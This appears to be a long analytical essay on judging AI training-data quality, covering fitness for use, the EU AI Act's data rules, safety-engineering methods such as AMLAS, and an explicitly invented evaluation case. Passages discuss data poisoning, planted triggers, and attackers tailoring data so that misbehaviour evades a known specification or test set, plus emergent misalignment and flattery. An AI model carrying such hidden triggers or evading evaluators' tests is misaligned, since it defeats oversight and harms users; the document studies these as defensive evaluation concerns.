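*Error component in spatial data* (1991) reports that the committee's task force formally adopted fitness for use as the definition of quality for what became the Spatial Data Transfer Standard, the national standard for exchanging such data. The US Geological Survey likewise makes producers responsible for truthful labels and users responsible for judging fitness. It explains that an error of 20 metres may not matter to one user but may be critical for a company laying a pipeline beside a road.

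A quality report can serve both definitions of quality. Under ISO's *Geographic information*, a producer can use the report to check a dataset against the product's specification, and a user can use it to check the same dataset against the needs of an application. In a trial that Chrisman describes, contractors for the telephone company Bell South wrote an adequate report for a finished project at little extra cost. They found that the main difficulty was the writing.

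Users may not read a dataset's quality label. *Exposing Uncertainty*, a thesis on the consumers of spatial data, argues that information about quality plays virtually no role in the typical consumer's choice. Consumers look for a description they can understand, then try the data and form their own opinion. UCGIS's *Data Evaluation, Metadata, and Data Quality*, a reference article for the field, also describes viewing a dataset beside the alternatives as a common and simple way to evaluate it. If this is typical, users' freedom to try the data may matter more than the label.

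### Datasheets for datasets

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for AI, the datasheet for datasets. The people who make a dataset answer questions about why and how they made it, what it contains, how they processed it and who will maintain it. They also list the tasks it has been used for and any it should not be used for. Like a map's quality report, a datasheet describes the data without setting a minimum quality.

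For a company that downloads a dataset and trains its own model, a datasheet serves much the same purpose. The company can read it, look at the records, remove some of them and run a trial. Judging fitness from the datasheet is harder. A pipeline company that needs to be within 5 metres can tell at once that a map accurate to 20 metres won't do, but a developer who reads that a dataset contains 10,000 sets of numbers written by another model can't tell from that description alone what effect training on them will have.

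Most people who use a general-purpose model are in a weaker position, because the developer has the dataset and they receive only the model. They cannot check whether a datasheet is accurate. If it reveals a fault, they usually can't correct the data and retrain, whereas a meteorologist can correct rain gauge readings for wind. Chrisman expected consumers to drive out poor data by not acquiring them, but a model's users can reject poor data only by rejecting the whole model, including what it learned from good data.

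*A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can fail as a good tool for evaluating data when the people who generate the data are separated from those who use them. Its example is microbiome research, where the users are scientists who work with data. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash is much further from the people who chose its training text.

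Users can still test the model on their own tasks, which gives more direct evidence of fitness than a datasheet does. A law firm can have the model summarise last year's contracts and compare the results with summaries its lawyers wrote. Such a test will probably miss misbehaviour that only a rare cue triggers, though users could draw on a truthful datasheet to decide what to test.

### Whose purpose counts

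It is reasonable to let users judge fitness when they bear the consequences, but sometimes other people bear them. USGS warns that a company that misunderstands how accurately a map shows a pipeline may send a crew to dig in the wrong place, which could kill them. The company decides that the map is good enough, and the crew may have no say.

Some users want help with fraud. Suppose the model trained on A scores 0.8 at writing scam letters and the model trained on B scores 0.2. If breadth is the number of uses with a score of at least 0.5, A gets credit for helping with fraud and rises to a tie with B at three uses each. The fitness formula can correct this by giving such help a negative value, weighted by how often people ask for it.

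This is still too lenient, because an average measures the risk from a random harmful request, and misusers choose their requests. Suppose a model refuses or fails at 999 harmful tasks out of 1,000 and helps with the last one. A random harmful request succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, but a person who tries them all will find the one that works and can tell others about it. Misusers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Misusers also choose between models, so a model slightly more helpful to them than its competitors may attract far more than its share of misusers.

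For misuse, then, the worst case is a better guide than the average, though it need not be the worst case imaginable. Misusers have limited time, money and skill, and some could do the same harm with a search engine, so the relevant quantity is the most additional harm that a realistic misuser could do with the model. A developer could set a limit on this harm and, among the datasets that stay within it, choose the one with the best average for ordinary uses. If A exceeds the limit and B does not, the developer would choose B even if nobody ever asks for medical advice.

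Limiting a model to prevent misuse mainly harms people who meant no harm. Choosing B to obstruct fraudsters gives every student a worse tutor. That may be worthwhile to prevent people from losing their savings, but probably not to prevent some plagiarised essays. Deciding requires comparing the purposes themselves, and fitness for use does not explain how to do that. Watkins (2024), in *The Adequacy of purposes for data*, begins to address this problem for science. In a case study of using ecological data from the distant past to predict how coral reefs will respond to climate change, Watkins argues that researchers can evaluate purposes as well as data, and proposes productivity as one standard. This suits research, but it does not rule out harmful purposes such as fraud, which can be productive for the person who commits it.

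For a general-purpose model, the comparison has to include people who never use it, such as the person who receives the scam letter or the person whose criminal record the model made up. They do not appear as users in the records a developer uses to estimate the weights, and they cannot protect themselves by switching to another model.

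## What law requires of training data

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets quality criteria for the data used to train "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or rank emergency patients by urgency. For general-purpose models, it mostly requires developers to describe their training data.

### Article 10 and the intended purpose

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The Act does not define these criteria. For a system that ranks emergency patients, they might raise the following questions.

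| Criterion | Question about the patient records |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Do they show what a nurse knows when the patient arrives, or only diagnoses made days later? |
| Sufficiently representative | Do they include enough children and very old people? |
| Free of errors, as far as possible | Did staff record the urgency levels correctly? |
| Complete, as far as possible | Are blood pressure readings missing for the sickest patients? |

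Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds. It requires data to have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider, usually the developer, intends the system to be used. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system is meant to be used, so records from a city hospital may not be good enough for a system meant for a rural one. Several datasets can meet the criteria in combination, so a provider can fill gaps in one with data from another.

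The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the idea to EU product safety law.

Article 10 therefore makes fitness for use a legal requirement. If the patient records cover only adults, they are not sufficiently representative for a system sold to every emergency department. The same records may become representative if the provider changes its instructions to say "adults only". Crosby's inspector would have to read the instructions before judging the records.

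Article 10 of the EU AI Act compares training data with the system's purpose, rather than measuring fitness by training a model. A separate article covers the finished system's accuracy and robustness. A provider that labels data carelessly may therefore break Article 10 even if its system works well. A provider may also comply by using clean, representative data that produces a deceptive system. It would then have met the criteria without achieving their aim, which the recital behind the article, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives as a system that performs as intended and safely.

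Article 10 also omits foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines separately and covers under risk management. Data can therefore be fit for the declared purpose even if they make the system useful to fraudsters.

Article 10 sets criteria for the data and also regulates how providers manage them. Providers must consider where the data came from, state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps. These duties resemble provenance and documentation requirements, but the Act ties them, like the criteria, to the system's intended purpose.

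It is less clear how the article applies to a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which on a literal reading includes the pretraining corpus. But a company that builds a patient-ranking system on someone else's model usually has not seen that corpus, and would find it very hard to show that trillions of words from the web are representative of emergency patients.

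### Models without an intended purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 10's criteria would have little to refer to here. The European Commission's *Article 53* instead gives the developers of these models four duties:

- to keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- to give information to companies that build on the model;
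- to have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

The technical documentation requirement comes closest to addressing data quality. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the documentation must cover the type and provenance of the data, how the developer cleaned and filtered them, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources or identifiable biases. The annex does not define an unsuitable source. The documentation must also list the tasks the model is intended to perform, but the annex does not require the data to suit those tasks. A developer that accurately described a poor filter could still satisfy this part of the annex.

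According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the public summary is instead meant to make training data more transparent and help people, especially copyright holders, exercise their rights. Developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content, but they do not have to disclose the exact mixture of data. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two corpora in it can differ in size by a factor of nearly 10,000.

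The template also covers how developers removed illegal content, but explicitly excludes how they select data to make a model more capable. Developers can therefore keep secret the classifiers they use to identify high-quality text. However, a developer that trains on text generated by another model must name that model if it is on the market, and otherwise provide information about it. In its notice, the Commission justifies this requirement partly by fair competition, but a buyer worried about subliminal learning would also want this information.

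The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check individual works. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) likewise assesses the quality of the summaries rather than the data, and a summary of terrible data can still be good if it is honest and complete.

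Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover the Article 53 obligations, while its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission. Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk, deciding whether the model meets them, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

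BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists filtering and cleaning training data among the Code's examples of safety measures. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether such measures work. Removing every document on a filter's list would not be enough if the model remained dangerous. This test is close to fitness for use, with safety as the use, but the Code applies it to the model rather than the data.

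None of these duties sets a quality standard for a general-purpose model's training data. The copyright policy comes closest, because it requires developers to respect rights that copyright owners have reserved. This restricts where data may come from, regardless of how the data affect the model.

Article 10 of the Act applies to a general-purpose system once somebody gives it a high-risk purpose. Whoever does so becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended rules, the original provider must then supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Act thus deals with unknown uses by making whoever chooses the high-risk use responsible for it, even though that person can't change the pretraining data.

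### The position in December 2026

The Article 10 criteria do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them in July, partly because the standards meant to help providers comply were late. It did not change the dates for the duties for general-purpose models.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 53 duties for models released since 2 August 2025 | Already apply |
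| Public summaries for older models | By 2 August 2027 |
| Article 10 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| Article 10 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duty to publish a summary of training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For now, however, a company selling recruitment software faces no fine under Article 10 for training it on unrepresentative data, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

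High-risk systems already on the market when the criteria take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The omnibus also stopped Article 10 from applying directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding rules to the machinery regulation by August 2028.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited the sale of AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The omnibus lists data cleaning as a possible safeguard, alongside refusal training and output controls. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Proof that the training set contained no such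 images would not be enough, which is sensible because image generators trained without unsafe images can still produce them.

The omnibus also allows developers of general-purpose models to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. It states that this permission does not oblige them to look for such biases.

### Presumption of conformity

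EU product law often states a goal and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. A harmonised standard is one that these bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. Signing or following the Code of Practice does not create this presumption.

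Two of the bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a standard on datasets, prEN 18284. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes it as setting requirements for creating and managing datasets, with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which are almost word for word the four criteria in Article 10. The standard would provide measures of data quality for the Act, as ISO/IEC 5259 does for companies that adopt it voluntarily.

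The German standards body DIN says the project began in September 2024 and lists the standard as a planned document. The responsible committee has published 18 standards documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The published documents include a 2026 standard for quality management systems under the Act and a 2024 technical report on data quality. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, work on the standards is continuing despite the postponement.

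Some of the law's wording is hard to turn into a measurement. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, a convenor of the working group, asks how to standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled", phrases from the rules on sensitive data. "Sufficiently representative" poses a similar problem. A single threshold for all providers would be easy for inspectors to check but would ignore each provider's purpose. If the standard let providers derive thresholds from their own purposes, it would preserve the logic of Article 10, but compliance would mainly show that they had followed the procedure.

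Suppose the standard required each age group's share of the records to be at least half its share of the patients. A dataset could pass and still include almost nobody with dementia. Such patients may be unable to describe their symptoms, so a system trained on that dataset might rank them as less urgent than they are. The presumption would give this false pass legal protection, because an authority that objected would have to show that the data were not sufficiently representative, instead of the provider having to show that they were.

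The protection extends only as far as the standard covers the legal requirement. Authorities can act against a system that presents a risk even if it complies with the Act. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to a bad standard, which may lead the Commission to withdraw the reference to it. But such an objection needs evidence, and the best evidence is likely to come from systems already in use.

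False rejections matter too, even though following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider whose data fail the standard may show another way that the data meet Article 10. This costs more, and for some regulated products the manufacturer also loses the option of avoiding an outside assessment. Where product law gives that option to manufacturers that follow harmonised standards, the omnibus keeps it only for those that have also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer with useful but nonconforming data may therefore find it easier to discard them.

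The four metrics seem unlikely to detect the more surprising dangers in training data. Davenport's outline of a June 2025 draft has sections on poisoned data and poisoned annotations, with cross-references to cybersecurity. Subliminal learning can happen without an attacker, so rules against poisoning might not cover it. The outline also covers the "semantic independence" of test data, which could help with test questions that appear reworded in the training data.

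### California and the FDA

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions such as those built only for national defence. As with the European template, the summary must cover sources, copyright, personal information and synthetic data. Developers must also explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and what any cleaning or processing was meant to achieve.

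These questions are about fitness, and the European public summary has no equivalent. But the law sets no standard for the answers, so a developer of a general-purpose chatbot could write that a broad range of text supports a broad range of tasks, which would be true of almost any large corpus.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from a stated purpose, but it can ask for evidence that a medical device achieves that purpose. A device's intended use depends on the objective intent of those responsible for its labelling, which the FDA infers from their claims, the device's design and the circumstances of its sale. For AI devices, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles in 2021 that call for data representing the intended patients and for test data independent of the training data.

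Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes to a device, including retraining on new data. The plan sets out how the manufacturer will collect the data, retrain the device and test it, and what performance it must reach. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This combines the two definitions of quality more closely than Article 10 does, because the data must follow a written procedure and the retrained device must pass tests chosen for its use.

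The method suits a device that detects one disease in one kind of scan. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot whose users describe their symptoms to it even though the developer does not offer it for diagnosis. Even for a device the FDA has authorised, a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use it for something else does not by itself establish a new intended use, so the tests may continue to cover only the original use.

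## Choosing a definition for a safety evaluation

European law sets no quality standard for the data behind a general-purpose model. An evaluator who has to say whether such data are safe to train on must therefore decide what would settle the question. There are four main positions:

- Specification only: the data are acceptable if they meet a list of requirements written beforehand.
- Fitness only: the data are acceptable if models trained on them behave safely.
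- Validated specification: the evaluator derives requirements from stated hazards, then runs training experiments to find out whether they are the right ones.
- Hazard by hazard: some hazards call for a specification, and others for tests of a trained model.

### Inspecting the data or testing the model

An inspector can check data against a specification before training begins, and an outside auditor can repeat the check without the developer's model or computers. The results are also hard to dispute: a developer whose model does badly on a test can call the questions unrealistic, but it has little basis for contesting a finding that a tenth of its documents have no known source.

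However, harmful data can still meet a specification. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that safety engineering defines safety in terms of the harm a system may do even while it meets its specification. For example, an automated car may have to move into the correct lane before a turn, and it could do so by cutting in front of a lorry. Engineers therefore add a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

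Defenders of specifications can add a requirement whenever someone discovers a new danger, much as building codes grow after fires. This works well for known dangers, but finding new ones still requires training models and observing what they do. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by testing models fine-tuned on insecure code, not by reading the code.

People who would judge training data only by fitness for use start from the model's behaviour, because that is what harms people. Data that look bad have sometimes produced a better-behaved model, as the 4chan posts did after preference training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might use behaviour in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer would set red lines for dangerous capabilities, test the model against them and conclude that it could not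 cause serious harm even if it tried.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that no other safety-critical industry would accept tests at deployment in place of careful decisions during development. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering choices, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The objection has less force for AI training data because careful choices about data are weaker evidence of safety. Engineers can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, but nobody can yet calculate from a corpus how a model will treat its users. Even so, tests of a finished model suit the decision to release it better than the decision to use a dataset, because they come too late to decide whether to train the model and may miss behaviour that depends on an untested cue.

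### Combining the two

A validated specification keeps the early, repeatable check for conformance and uses evidence about model behaviour to correct the requirements. The evaluator lists hazards (conditions that can lead to harm) and writes requirements to control them. Training experiments then test whether data that meet the requirements produce safer models. If the data do not, the evaluator withholds approval while rewriting the requirements.

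The experiments cover only the hazards on the list, usually in small models, and may make an incomplete specification look more reliable than it is. Judging fitness alone can also miss hazards, because testers must still decide what to test for. An advantage of validated requirements is that inspectors can apply them to later datasets with little work, at least while the data and models stay similar.

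The reason to choose a definition separately for each hazard is that hazards arise in different ways. A model may repeat a home address from its training data, so a requirement that excludes addresses acts directly on the hazard. Removing text has also worked fairly well for keeping specialist knowledge out of models. But a model can learn flattery from a pattern across thousands of answers that each look harmless, so testing the model is more likely to expose it than checking each answer.

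A developer could abuse this flexibility by choosing, for each hazard, whichever definition its data satisfy. Hazards also interact. For instance, removing medical documents made it harder to teach a model which medical questions to refuse. An evaluator can address both problems by fixing the definition for each hazard before examining the data, and by testing the final mixture for all the hazards. This closes most of the loopholes, but it brings back much of the work that dividing the hazards between the two definitions was supposed to save.

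### Verification and validation

Safety engineers call the two kinds of check verification and validation. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of both from ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive document on AI safety. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a product meets its specified requirements, which corresponds to conformance to specification. Validation confirms that the product meets the requirements for a specific intended use, which corresponds to fitness for use.

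One sample requirement is that a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails, and deleting the other 1,500 would leave too few images. A program can check this requirement in seconds, but counting images cannot show whether 10,000 are enough for a car to recognise pedestrians.

Another requirement allows other objects to hide at most 70 percent of a pedestrian. Abbaspour and colleagues verify this carefully, checking values just either side of the limit, such as 69.9 and 70.1 percent. But a child stepping out between parked cars may be 80 percent hidden, and a dataset with no such children would still conform.

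Verification and validation can alternate over the life of a dataset. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800, which runs from requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. The lifecycle is meant to find shortcomings in a dataset that could affect safety, and a safety analysis during this process may lead to new requirements.

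The word "validation" causes confusion because engineers use it in different ways. According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), data validation under the aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 checks whether the data requirements are correct and complete for the system's intended function. In AMLAS, a method from the University of York, data validation checks datasets against the data requirements, which would count as verification under ISO/PAS 8800. Machine-learning engineers also call the data they use to tune a model a "validation set". A buyer offered "validated data" should ask which check the supplier did.

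### Three documents for a railway camera

Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, worked out how to specify the data for a camera that reads the light signals beside a railway track, a job that train drivers do now. Existing standards already cover data such as airport maps. There, the precision an aircraft needs on its path, together with the algorithm that computes the path, determines how precisely a map must locate a runway. In machine learning the algorithm itself comes from the data, so engineers find it much harder to derive requirements in this way. Picard and colleagues propose three documents:

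- A Dataset Definition Standard collects general recommendations for any machine-learning dataset. Their first version has about 50.
- A Dataset Requirement Specification adapts these recommendations to one system and adds requirements from the system itself, such as the range of light levels by day and night.
- A Dataset Verification Plan gives a procedure for checking each requirement. For the height of the sun, a program compares the images with the specified distribution and allows an error of 10 percent in each category.

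The team writes the verification plan before collecting any images, because the program that calculates the sun's height needs each photograph's time and position, which nobody can reliably add afterwards.

Deciding which features of the world to specify is the hard part. Drivers know that speed and changes of contrast affect how well they see a signal, but an algorithm may be less sensitive to these and more sensitive to temperature, which does not affect a driver's eyesight. Picard and colleagues therefore trace the light's path from the signal to the sensor and list everything that could alter the image, such as rain, vibration or the tilt of the track. They admit that a feature's relevance depends on the learning algorithm, which may not exist yet, and suggest refining the specification as the system develops.

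Nobody knows how to list the properties that a safety specification for text data should cover. If a student model picked up a preference for cats from numbers generated by a teacher model, an engineer who traced the numbers back to that teacher might still not know which property of them carried the preference.

### From a stop sign to a dataset

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides assurance into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

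The main idea is that every requirement on the data should trace back to a hazard. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a car that has to obey stop signs:

1. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful human driver.
2. From the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance, they derive a requirement for the component that detects signs. It must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
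3. They translate this and related requirements into a score for the model. Its mean average precision, which combines how well it finds, names and locates objects, must be at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
4. They derive requirements on the data under four headings: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. All signs must be ones found on British roads, for instance, and the box that marks a stop sign must contain the whole sign.

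The engineers then have to justify in a written report why data that meet these requirements are enough for a safe model. If the model later fails its tests, they may go back and change the data or the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure, which was trained on patient records that were 93.6 percent male, although doctors would use it for both sexes. An explicit requirement on balance could have caught the imbalance.

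Completeness is hard to achieve even for road signs. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the dataset must represent every viable one. Real photographs will not cover them all, so the engineers in the example add synthetic images of heavy rain.

AMLAS and the railway method can also produce conflicting requirements. Paterson and colleagues ask for equal numbers of each road sign. Picard and colleagues recommend that each class appear as often in the data as it will in service, unless engineers can justify a difference. A dataset with rare and common signs in their natural proportions would meet Picard's requirement but not Paterson's. Engineers could decide which requirement suits a particular car by training one detector on each kind of dataset and counting the stop signs each detector misses.

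Neither method requires such a comparison. AMLAS tests the finished model, but a good result does not show which data requirements contributed to it, or whether any were unnecessary. Paterson and colleagues list as an open question how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective. Training experiments that vary only the data would help answer it.

### When nobody can list the operating conditions

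The stop-sign derivation depends on an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system should work safely. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, give a simple example for a car, in which 40 percent of driving takes place in fine weather by day, 30 percent in fine weather at night, 20 percent in rain by day and 10 percent in rain at night. The acceptable error rates can differ between the four. They propose treating test data with this distribution as the model's requirements and training data as its design.

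A general assistant has no braking distance from which to derive a requirement, and a four-part table can't cover what people ask it. If 20 features of a conversation mattered, such as language, subject and the user's age, and each had four levels, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations. Khlaaf calls evaluating such models intractable without defined operating conditions. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is primarily for traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the industrial group behind the railway work, is also limited to models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service.

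Khlaaf proposes defining the operating conditions for each application anyway. This works for a bank that uses a general-purpose model to answer questions about mortgages. It helps less with the pretraining data, which the developer chose before the bank became a customer.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the operational conditions from data, whereas experts have traditionally written them early in development. A developer could try this with the conversation logs of an earlier assistant. But the resulting conditions would describe past users, and might leave out future uses and the rare requests of people who mean harm.

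*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests a more radical approach, which is to avoid the problem by using simpler models for many safety-critical tasks. That is sensible advice for railway signals, but the problem remains for general assistants because people will still ask them about things like chest pain.

A developer can also start from hazards without listing every use. In their case study, Feakins and colleagues build a safety argument around two hazardous events, a model deceiving its developers and a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This approach still links requirements to harm, but the developer can no longer claim that the analysis is complete. An evaluator can conclude that a dataset did not increase the listed hazards under the tested conditions, whereas a car's engineers hope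 to show that it is safe throughout its domain.

### Five considerations

The choice between the four positions depends on who is evaluating, what they can see and which mistakes they can afford.

| Consideration | Specification only | Fitness only | Validated specification | Hazard by hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the evaluator needs | Data and records | A trained model, or the means to train one | Data, records and the means to train | Varies with the hazard |
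| Verdict before full training | Yes | Only from smaller trial models | Yes, after trial runs | For some hazards |
| Possible tampering | Weak if the attacker knows the list | Weak if a secret cue triggers the behaviour | Harder to defeat, but not secure | Allows extra checks for tampering |
| Knowledge or behaviour | Better for knowledge | Better for behaviour | Either, if a trial model can show the hazard | Uses the better method for each |
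| Cost of errors | False rejections usually stay hidden | Late discovery wastes the training run | Trials can reveal both kinds of error | Can tolerate different errors for each hazard |

The choice of definition often depends on what the evaluator can access. A regulator may receive only the dataset and have no model to test, while a customer may receive only the model and be unable to inspect the data. The choice also depends on what the people using the evaluation can understand. One of the four data scientists interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) said that customers do not understand performance measures. Such customers may find a list of requirements easier to question than a score, regardless of which is better evidence.

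If someone may have tampered with the data, the evaluator faces a problem of security as well as safety. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile people. An attacker who knows the specification can write data that passes it, and one who knows the tests can tie the misbehaviour to a cue missing from them. Under AMLAS, developers already do not see the final test data, so they cannot tune the model to it. An evaluator could likewise keep some requirements and test prompts secret until the verdict and publish them afterwards, but outsiders could not then criticise them in advance.

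The cost of errors determines how much checking is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that a dataset is harmful, s the share of harmful datasets that a check catches and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly rejects. Let H be the loss from using a harmful dataset, V the loss from rejecting a harmless one and c the cost of the check. Compared with accepting every dataset, the check pays for itself when

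q × s × H > (1 − q) × f × V + c

Suppose that 2 percent of datasets are harmful, and that a training experiment catches 60 percent of these and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the others. The experiment costs $30,000 and each false rejection costs $200,000, so the expected cost on the right-hand side is $39,800. If a harmful dataset would cause $10 million of damage, the expected damage prevented, on the left-hand side, is $120,000 and the experiment is worthwhile. If it would cause $1 million, the left-hand side falls to $12,000, and a cheap specification may be the better choice. The probability q is usually the least certain number, and for catastrophic harms H is almost as uncertain.

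### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. A company plans to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter general assistant on a new corpus of ten million documents, and asks an outside evaluator whether this is safe. The corpus consists of six million conversations written by another company's model, three million questions and answers from web forums, and one million coding tasks. The evaluator receives the documents, the suppliers' records and a one-billion-parameter model from the same family as the assistant, but not the assistant itself.

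The evaluator lists hazards using a hazard and operability study, one of four methods that Abbaspour and colleagues describe for datasets. The evaluator applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data. For example, "less" could point to too few refusals of dangerous requests, and "wrong" to faulty code. The method relies heavily on its users' judgement, so the evaluator also reviews published experiments on harmful data. Before opening the corpus, the evaluator commits to five requirements and a test for each hazard.

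| Hazard | Requirement on the data | Test of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of private information | At most one document in 10,000 contains a private home address | Requests for people's addresses |
| Help with biological weapons | A named classifier flags no document | Specialist biology questions |
| Broad misalignment | At most 0.5 percent of coding answers contain a security flaw that the user did not request | Open questions, some in the format of the coding tasks |
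| Abuse | No document contains an insult from a fixed list | Prompts about social groups |
| Planted triggers | Suppliers identify the source of every batch | Prompts built from rare phrases in the corpus |

Readers then check a random sample of 30,000 documents, which takes 500 hours at a minute each, and find no home addresses. The corpus therefore meets the first requirement with 95 percent confidence, although as many as 1,000 documents with addresses could remain.

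A security specialist finds unrequested flaws in 45 of the sample's 3,000 coding tasks, or 1.5 percent, which is three times the limit. Forty of the 45 come from a single batch of 100,000 tasks. About 300 of the sampled tasks came from that batch, so roughly 13 percent of the batch is faulty. The rate among the other 2,700 tasks is 0.2 percent. Automatic checks of the whole corpus flag 600 documents about dangerous biology, which the company deletes, and 200,000 documents that contain insults.

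The evaluator tests whether the failed requirements matter, instead of rejecting the corpus on the specification alone. The evaluator trains three small models on the corpus and three more on the same amount of text from the company's previous fine-tuning data. The corpus has about 5 billion tokens, so by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each run needs 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 21 hours on one H100 chip. Besides the planned tests, the evaluator runs a standard set of tests for faults that are not on the list, such as flattery.

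| Average result | Previous data | New corpus | Revised corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Misaligned answers to questions in the coding format | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Agreement with a user's false statement | 18% | 31% | 19% |
| Abusive replies | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Abusive comments correctly identified | 84% | 91% | 90% |

The results support the requirement on insecure code, because three models trained without the faulty batch give misaligned answers to only 0.3 percent of the questions in the coding format. But the ban on insults doesn't help, because models trained without the 200,000 flagged documents are just as abusive as before and identify only 83 percent of abusive comments. The evaluator replaces the ban with a narrower requirement that the assistant in the documents not insult anyone, which lets the company keep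 the forum posts.

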